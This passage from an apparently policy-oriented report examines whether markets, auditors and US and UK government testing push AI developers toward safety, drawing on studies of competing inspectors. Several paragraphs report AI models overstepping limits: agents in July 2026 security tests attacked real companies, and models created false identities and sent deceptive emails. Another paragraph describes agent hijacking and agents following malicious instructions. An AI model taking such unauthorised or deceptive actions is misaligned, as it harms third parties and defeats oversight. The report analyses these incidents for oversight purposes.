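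This is weak evidence about AI buyers in general. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and one of the two systems had already shut down. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. The study also concerned organisations' own AI systems, not frontier models before release. But a company that won't pay for an outside review of the system it depends on seems unlikely to pay more for a model because outsiders tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

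Kim and colleagues suggest examining a project before anyone builds it, when mistakes are easier to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. They also suggest studying whether published assurance reports would put market pressure on companies. Reports that were more than a formality would help a buyer compare suppliers.

### Did Anthropic's customers buy safety?

Anthropic is the usual example of a developer that profits from being careful. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told WIRED in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She compared Anthropic's openness about its models' failures to a carmaker publishing crash tests to show how it had improved its cars. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which have good reasons to want a reliable supplier. Its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion in August 2026.

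In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, published a widely quoted estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate drew on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers. Two years earlier, by Menlo's estimate, OpenAI had 50% and Anthropic 12%. Menlo's investment gives it a reason to present Anthropic favourably, and a survey this small can't measure spending precisely, but the direction of change fits Anthropic's revenue growth.

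Menlo attributed Anthropic's success mainly to its models' performance, especially in writing software. In a smaller survey of 150 technical leaders in mid-2025, Menlo found that 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. It concluded that customers switched for better performance more than for lower prices. If so, Anthropic's success shows that a company with a reputation for safety can win customers, but it doesn't show that they chose the company for that reputation.

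The two explanations are hard to separate because buyers often mean reliability when they talk about safety. A model that makes fewer mistakes and doesn't delete files without permission is both safer and more useful. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are different, because their results don't affect the quality of a customer's software.

Some safeguards make a product worse for honest customers. A business mostly notices a filter when it blocks a legitimate request. A security company that tests its clients' networks, for example, may prefer a model that refuses less. It could easily choose the less careful developer without wanting anyone to misuse the model.

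A better test would look at which model customers choose when the models perform equally well but only one has had a thorough outside evaluation. Surveys that ask buyers to rank "safety" or "security" on a list can't replace this, because buyers can say that safety matters without giving anything up for it.

### After the July incidents

The break-ins of July 2026, in which AI agents undergoing security tests attacked real companies, gave customers a new reason to reconsider their suppliers. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, but its customers do not appear to have left in large numbers, as its revenue between July and September was 45% higher than in the previous quarter. Departures could take longer than that to affect revenue, however, because a customer may have a long contract or need months to change its software.

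Customers also had few obviously safer choices, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents within about two months. When several large suppliers have the same kind of failure, customers can't easily punish one by switching to another, so each supplier has less commercial reason to be careful.

Bank supervisors gave the clearest response. An October Reuters report in Khaleej Times describes American regulators asking banks how they limit and monitor AI agents, whether people still make the key decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. European supervisors pressed banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. Banks can answer most of the American regulators' questions without asking how a developer tested its model.

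Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, urged other executives to join an industry group on AI risks. A group of large customers could ask developers for things no single bank could get, including longer outside tests before release. But banks compete with each other to adopt AI agents, and Michael Woodbridge, a security specialist at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, said adoption was often outpacing controls. A bank that waits for a better-tested model may fear losing business to one that doesn't, just as a developer fears that a rival will release first.

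## What happens when the inspected firm chooses its inspector

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators become more lenient when they compete for developers' business. There are few evaluators, and most of their contracts are secret. Economists have measured this in other industries, where they can compare records from thousands of inspections.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

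New York State requires emissions tests for cars and leaves the testing to private garages, dealers and petrol stations. The state fixes the price, so a station can't attract drivers with a discount, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. The fee is small compared with what a station earns from a loyal customer's repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

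Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The average station had 1.6 competitors within 0.2 miles. After controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the researchers found that each additional competitor within that distance was associated with an increase of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. This effect is small compared with the overall pass rate of 93%. They estimated that about 39,000 more tests would have been failed if no station had had a competitor nearby, an increase of 2% on the roughly 2 million recorded failures. But the dirtiest 5% of cars produce half of all emissions, so a small number of false passes can do a lot of harm.

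The details suggest that cheating explains the higher pass rates in areas with many stations. Stations that tested only their owners' fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were close. A mechanic can wipe a car's stored fault codes before a test, and this works better on cars built before 2001 because the rules for them are looser. Competition had a strong effect on pass rates for those cars, but the effect disappeared for newer ones. Stations in their first year of testing responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove cause and effect, because competition between stations doesn't arise at random.

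Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. They once charged the investors who used their ratings, but in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying spread, they began to charge the borrowers instead. Borrowers want high ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business until a third, Fitch, expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but grew much faster in some industries than in others.

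*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's market share to study ratings by the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, their ratings were higher by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for one company in five. With stricter controls, the figure was one in nine and only weakly significant. Ratings also became worse at predicting financial trouble. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

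Companies couldn't have caused this by avoiding the stricter agency, since Moody's and S&P rate almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the more likely explanation. An agency has a reason to be accurate if a good reputation will earn it profits for years, and a new rival reduces those profits. Feedback is also slow, because many bonds get their first rating 10 or 20 years before they fall due. They contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose forecasts soon prove right or wrong and who are paid indirectly by the investors who use those forecasts. A 2010 study by Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition had good effects on analysts.

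The result for credit ratings is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business. The emissions study is therefore the better evidence that competition among inspectors can weaken inspection.

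### Taking the choice away from the inspected firm

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that might pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could examine the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, and most paid less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

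Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
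- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes cut such reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants' pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity.

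Random assignment makes this the strongest of the studies. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped independently. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and spot checks do little if an auditor needs a reputation for leniency to get its next client. The old system already had limits on repeat audits and a threat to strike off dishonest auditors, but these had not been enough.

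### Grades that customers can see

Los Angeles County's hygiene grades put pressure on restaurants through their customers. Before restaurants had to display their grades in 1998, county inspectors already scored hygiene, but only about a quarter of restaurants were clean enough for an A. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 paper by Jin and Leslie, found that inspection scores then rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. The 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning that Dranove and Jin cited also comes from this paper.

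That fall is now in serious doubt. It did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better methods and added more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. California's largest salmonella outbreak had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would probably have declined even without grading.

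Higher scores don't prove that kitchens are cleaner either, since an inspector may mark more generously when a bad grade can lose a restaurant customers. There is still evidence that diners paid attention to the cards, but even that may not apply to other products. Leslie told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that people choosing a health insurer want different things, so a single grade would be less useful to them.

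### Airlines under financial pressure

Competition might also make a company less safe by leaving it with less money, even if its inspectors are honest. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and lesser incidents, and the link was stronger among small airlines. But Rose measured profits, not competition, and an airline can also lose money because of fuel prices or a recession.

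A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal, where a small saving might be enough to reach it. If AI developers behave the same way, the company most tempted to cut testing would be one that could just beat a rival to release by hurrying. A company far ahead or too far behind to catch up would have less to gain.

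### Why some inspections worked better

Four questions help to explain the different results. The airlines are missing from the table because neither study examined their inspectors.

| Inspection | Who picks and pays the inspector? | Are results public and comparable? | Who suffers from a false pass? | How do errors come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in New York | The driver | Each car gets a pass or fail on a standard test | Mostly other people, who breathe the fumes | Occasional state checks, nearly 7,000 in 2010 |
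| Corporate credit ratings | The borrower usually pays | Yes, on well-known scales | Investors, who don't pay for the ratings | Defaults, often years later |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The regulator gets a standard report | Mostly people living nearby | Rarely |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers pick and a central fund pays | The regulator gets the same report | Mostly people living nearby | Engineers repeat a fifth of the readings |
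| Restaurant grades in Los Angeles | The county | Yes, in the window | The customer | Illness, though it is hard to trace to one meal |

The two Gujarat systems are the cleanest comparison because the plants, pollution limits and victims were the same in both. Auditors became more honest even though no customer cared about the audits. But a regulator with the power to punish was reading their reports, and without that regulator the plants would have had little reason to respond.

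Making credit ratings public and comparable did not reliably keep them accurate. Investors could easily see that one company had a better rating than another, but they couldn't tell for years whether it deserved that rating. Publishing results therefore seems to help most when readers can soon find out which results were wrong.

The effect of competition also depended on what customers wanted. Restaurants competed for diners, who wanted clean kitchens, while emissions stations competed for drivers, who wanted to pass. An AI developer that hires an evaluator is in much the same position as the driver, unless its own customers insist on a strict test.

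### How AI evaluators compare

AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators, and commercial evaluators also depend on developers for fees. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access to unreleased models. A former METR researcher's complaint about this dependence suggests that needing access can create some of the same pressure as needing fees.

Evaluators publish some of their results, but these are hard to compare because each evaluator uses its own tests and has a different amount of time with a different version of the model. Most customers also have little reason to care which evaluator tested whether a model could help with weapons, since an attack would mostly harm people other than them.

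If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are hard to break and users break them on the first day, everyone will know the report was wrong. A report that a model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon is much harder to disprove, and disproving it might take an attack. So an evaluator can earn a reputation for accuracy on jailbreaks while nobody knows whether its judgements about weapons are any good.

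When developers choose their own evaluators, lenient evaluators could win business from strict ones. Suppose that a strict evaluator needs four weeks and a lenient one needs a week, and that customers see only the words "independently tested". Hiring the strict evaluator would take the developer three more weeks and earn it no extra trust. The lenient evaluator might be an honest consulting firm with long experience of privacy or product standards, whose review barely covers catastrophic risks. A developer that had just completed such a review could easily decide that it had no time for a second one.

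No developer is publicly known to have replaced a strict evaluator with a lenient one for this reason. OpenAI published Apollo's conclusion that its own tests of GPT-6 Astra had shown little, which counts against the idea that developers work only with evaluators who praise them. But a strict evaluator can keep its standards and still have no effect on a release. Apollo declined to make a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model without one.

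Some people doubt that leniency will spread, because many evaluators care deeply about catastrophic risks and have good relationships with the developers. Those relationships may also be a weakness, since psychologists cited by Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because some of the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed.

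The small number of qualified testers has mixed effects. By Becker and Milbourn's reasoning, an evaluator with few rivals has a more valuable reputation and more reason to protect it. New evaluators looking for their first clients might be tempted to be lenient, as new emissions-testing stations were in areas with many competitors. But an established evaluator might also be tempted, because it could lose much of its work if one of its few clients left.

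A small field also makes the Gujarat system harder to copy. The experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year. If only two or three teams can test a model for a particular biological danger, assigning one at random changes little. A central fund would be easier to set up, and Brundage and colleagues already propose in their frontier auditing paper that someone other than the developer should pay for the more demanding audits. A second team could also repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests, if developers gave it access to the same version of the model.

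### Where the comparison fails

The studies of emissions tests and credit ratings measure competition between inspectors, not between the companies they inspect, so they can't show whether OpenAI shortens its tests because Anthropic is about to release a model. The airline studies are closer to that question, but they only examine competition through its connection to the companies' finances.

A chimney is also easier to check than a language model. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants in the same place ten days after the auditor and compare both figures with a legal limit. But two honest teams can reach different conclusions about what a model can do because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A fund that paid AI evaluators for accuracy would first have to decide whose answer was right, and for catastrophic risks it might never know.

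AI evaluators also have different motives from garages. A garage that passes a polluting car wants the owner's repair business, whereas many people at METR and similar organisations took up this work because they were worried about AI. That worry probably makes them harder to corrupt, but it could also bias them towards finding danger, especially if their donors share it.

Finally, a New York driver needs a valid test, and a Gujarat plant that didn't submit an audit risked closure. An American AI developer needs no outsider's approval, so it has little reason to look for an evaluator who will pass its model. It will have more reason if laws or large customers begin to demand a favourable report. When Illinois begins requiring annual audits in 2028, large developers will be in a position much closer to that of the plants under Gujarat's old system.

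## Government testing in the United States and Britain

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law that requires developers to submit new models for government testing before release. Most large American developers do so voluntarily. They were less willing at first, and the British institute spent its early months trying to get access.

### Britain's early trouble getting access

Britain set up what is now UK AISI in November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the summit's published summary did not plainly commit any company to submitting its future models.

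By April 2024, according to Politico, neither OpenAI nor Meta had given Britain's AI Safety Institute a model to test before release, and Anthropic had not done so for its newest models, launched in March. London-based Google DeepMind had allowed some early testing of its Gemini models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

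Company insiders told Politico they feared that if Britain got models early, other countries might ask for the same. This worry has little to do with rivals, but it is reasonable because every extra tester takes up staff time just before a launch.

Governments can reduce the burden of testing by working together. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share research and model access, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June. On 29 August the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

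Later that year the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. According to the o1 report, the model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model tested.

In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft has since made an agreement with UK AISI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. All these arrangements are voluntary.

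### The agreements of May 2026

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match the Trump administration's AI policy.

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government may take part, and CAISI can test in classified environments. By the time of the statement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

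That total is hard to interpret because the statement doesn't break it down by company or say how long the evaluations took or whether any of them changed a release. It also mentions no minimum testing period or consequence for a bad result. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported in June that details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer was now taking part, but the five it counted did not include Meta. Meta attended a White House briefing on government testing in August but does not seem to have announced an agreement with CAISI.

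Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) pointed out that the May announcement was a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

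The administration initially disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested safety reviews like those the Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines, and other officials had to back away from the idea, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). An early draft of an executive order reportedly gave the government 90 days of access to a model. President Trump called off the first planned signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

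He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review with these main features:

- National security agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
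- A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" together, who get early access to strengthen the security of services such as banks and hospitals.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before the model's release. For a model like Mythos, which selected partners used for months before it went on general sale, the government's review could end long before most customers could buy it.

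The review also covers less than CAISI's work, which extends to biological and chemical weapons. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a nerve agent would not meet the order's definition.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished by the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the final version with selected companies. It had no plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), although the order classifies only the hacking tests and the threshold. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September, and no public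 version seems to have appeared since.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), it applies to closed models, which customers can use but not download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would review the models, which companies should submit as close to launch-ready as possible.

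Because the government asks for a nearly finished model, its 30-day review is likely to delay the launch more than a review of an early version would. With an early version, the government could test while the developer was still finishing the model, and the launch might not slip at all.

One reported rule could put companies that submit to review at an even greater disadvantage. Nolan, citing Axios, writes that models under review would be kept in high-security environments with limited employee access. The rule might only restrict who can enter the testing environment. But if it stopped a company's researchers from using the model at all, they would lose their best tool for a month, while a rival that skipped the review kept using its own.

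The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers. These centres have the staff and secure buildings, but adding another assessor would slow the review.

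### A smaller, quieter American institute

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while they put the order into effect. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations privately. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account of a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

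The US institute has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up his shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the institute under President Biden, later joined Anthropic. Almost anyone with recent experience of frontier models got it at one of the companies the institute tests, so a government that rules out such people will have few candidates with that experience.

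In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows Trump's decision to call the technology "super intelligence", which Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It is less clear who is in charge of dealing with developers. In May the Commerce Department called CAISI the industry's main contact in government, but by October the NSA was choosing which models to review, and a new Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence was to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies.

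The Associated Press reported in November that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre. According to the report, some critics fear that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

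OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, and the centre needs the money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British budget around $80 million. By the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, CAISSI's entire budget would pay for only 17 to 33 company audits of the least demanding kind.

UK AISI is well funded and has a more settled position, but it still depends on developers' consent. The time it had to test new Claude models fell to three working days in early 2026, and a bigger budget could not have prevented that.

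### Who tests first

In the summer and autumn of 2026, access to American models became a foreign policy issue. In June, the US government briefly blocked foreign users from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

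On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched three more models, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published.

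UK AISI did not address the reported request directly, but said it continued to work closely with the American government and both companies. It said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Its director, Henry de Zoete, had explained the earlier case by letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads Parliament's committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, which would mean that Anthropic did not single out the institute.

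The British can still test a model before release under a rule that Americans test first. Both governments examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. But suppose the tests can't overlap, and UK AISI needs eight days after an American review that takes the full 30. The developer must then wait 38 days, give the British less time or release the model without British testing. A developer worried about a rival's launch date is unlikely to wait, and if it shortens or skips the British tests, it can blame the American government.

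The order might make this arrangement permanent. UK AISI would get covered models only after the American review if foreign governments can become trusted partners, and might have to wait even longer if they can't. In August, Axios could not establish whether foreign governments were eligible, and British officials did not respond to its questions.

### Why companies agree to government tests

The best reason for a developer to agree to government testing is that the testers know things it doesn't. A company can ask its model how to build a nuclear weapon, but its staff may have no lawful way to find out whether the answer would work. People with security clearance can judge that, and they can compare a model's hacking with the methods of foreign intelligence services. Natasha Crampton, who is responsible for AI policy at Microsoft, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security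 expertise complemented the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

Developers have described benefits from government testing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. Combined with a known weakness, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The test took place after launch, but it gave OpenAI the kind of information a developer would want before release.

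Companies may also agree to voluntary tests to avoid compulsory ones. The 2024 agreements came the same week California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on large developers. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the company's testing agreement and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. The May 2026 agreements came a day after reports of a possible compulsory review.

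The timing is only weak evidence, because agreements like these take time to negotiate and the ones in May fulfilled a pledge that the Trump administration made in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also later supported the compulsory audits in Illinois, so they don't oppose every legal duty. They may mainly want to avoid different rules in every state.

Goodwill probably matters too, because the American government can seriously affect a developer without passing a law. In June 2026 it blocked Mythos over safety concerns, and about two weeks later it allowed Anthropic to supply the model to some trusted American companies, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). A company that sees this happen to a competitor has good reason to let officials examine its next model before it becomes public. According to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety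 tests, White House official says* (2026), Altman visited the White House to discuss the tests and OpenAI's coming models a few days before officials confirmed that the framework was complete. OpenAI then submitted Astra, and Altman called the process "productive".

But an agreement offers limited protection. The government blocked Mythos even though Anthropic had been working with the American institute since 2024. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

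There is less evidence that developers sign testing agreements because their rivals have. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic, though these companies often answer each other's product launches within weeks. Meta has no announced agreement and does not appear to have suffered for it. The alarm over Mythos better explains why the three companies signed in May, since it made the government more interested in testing and gave every developer more reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

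Government tests carry risks for a developer too. In July 2026, UK AISI tested models that had internet access and had important safeguards switched off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced these actions to a few connected behaviours, and it is adding network controls and live monitoring. Other developers may hesitate to lend outsiders a model without its safeguards.

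### What a customer learns from a secret test

A hospital or bank that knows a developer has an agreement with CAISI still doesn't know whether the centre tested the model it wants to buy, for how long, or what the testers found. The review under the June order is even harder to interpret, because neither the government nor the developer has to reveal whether a model was reviewed.

| | CAISSI's agreements | Review under the June order | UK AISI's tests |
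|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act against instructions |
| Time with a model | One week with recent Claude Opus models | Up to 30 days | Three to eight days with recent Claude models |
| What the public can see | No new reports since the pause in June 2026 | Nothing, unless the developer or government chooses to speak | Some of its own reports, plus findings in developers' system cards |

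Customers can't safely assume that a model poses little danger just because the government examined it before its release. The order gives officials no power to approve or reject a release, and the public doesn't know what result would worry them. The government could also have found a serious weakness and asked the developer to fix it later, or used its 30 days mainly to protect its own computers.

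The Cato Institute (2026), which usually argues for less regulation, complains that people outside the process can't find out what the criteria are, which companies are involved or why any decision was made. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules for AI, made much the same complaint on X. It called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public that doesn't work if only technology companies have read it.

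There are good reasons to keep parts of these tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models to pass. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability would also help criminals decide which model to misuse, and some of the government's knowledge of weapons has to stay classified. The government could still disclose which models it tested, for how many days, and whether the developer fixed the problems the testers found.

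CAISI's earlier reports showed that a government can publish useful findings. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. A bank choosing a model for its agents could use that comparison directly. But CAISI had an obvious national interest in a result that favoured American companies, and its reputation for accuracy would have been stronger if it had been as frank about American models.

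UK AISI's reports and its contributions to system cards, such as Astra's, are now the main public source of government findings. If American officials test every new model first and this leaves the British less time, the public could learn less about frontier models even though governments test more of them.

### When every large developer takes part

Between August 2024 and May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could tell customers that they had testing agreements with the American government and that Google, Microsoft and xAI did not. The agreements could in theory have signalled that the two companies were careful, though there is no evidence that they won either company any business. All five companies now take part, so having an agreement no longer distinguishes them from one another.

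Customers learn little from AI companies' testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) because the results are secret. When every company takes part, customers can't use participation to tell companies apart, but they could still compare published results. Car buyers, for example, can compare two cars whose makers are subject to the same crash tests, because the American government publishes the results.

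If every developer joined, testing could still cost each of them less. In a hypothetical case, a 30-day review costs a developer $50 million in postponed sales and another $200 million from customers who leave for rivals that didn't wait. If every rival waits too, the delay gives customers no reason to switch, and the cost falls to $50 million. A developer that would refuse to wait alone might therefore agree to wait if its rivals did too.

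That saving depends on all developers waiting for a similar time, but the order allows any period up to 30 days. If one developer gives the government 30 days and another gives it five, both have taken part, but the second can launch 25 days sooner. Neither has to reveal how long its review lasted, so the more careful developer may not learn that it waited longer. It is still likely to suspect this and to offer less time for its next model. Publishing the length of each review would reveal no secrets and would let developers check that they were all accepting a similar delay.

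Developers outside the scheme don't have to wait. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some observers told Nolan that the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles.

Smaller American developers worry instead that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", and companies that release open models aren't sure whether they could submit them for testing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also notes that a company left out of the August briefing could find it hard to decide whether to join a scheme it hasn't seen. Customers might then favour a large developer because it took part, without knowing whether its model did well, even if a small developer had a safer model but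 no way to show it.

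## The US government as a customer

The US government needs developers' consent to test frontier models, but it also buys them, and it can refuse to buy any model that no outsider has examined. It needs no new law to do so. Brundage and colleagues recommended in their auditing proposal that governments use their buying power this way. Federal buyers have mostly used it for other purposes, with rules on security, political neutrality, how well a product does an agency's work, and what the supplier lets the agency do with it.

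### What federal agencies ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells agencies how to buy and use AI. Guidance from the Department of Energy (2026) explains how OMB's three current memos fit together. In April 2025, OMB issued two of them, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, to replace the previous administration's rules.

M-25-21 comes closest to requiring a safety test. Before an agency uses AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system and plan for what could go wrong. If the agency can't see the code or the model, it can test the system by asking it questions and studying the answers. A veterans' hospital would therefore check whether a diagnostic tool misses sick patients, but not what else the underlying model could do. M-25-22 is mostly about protecting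 the government's data and avoiding dependence on one supplier.

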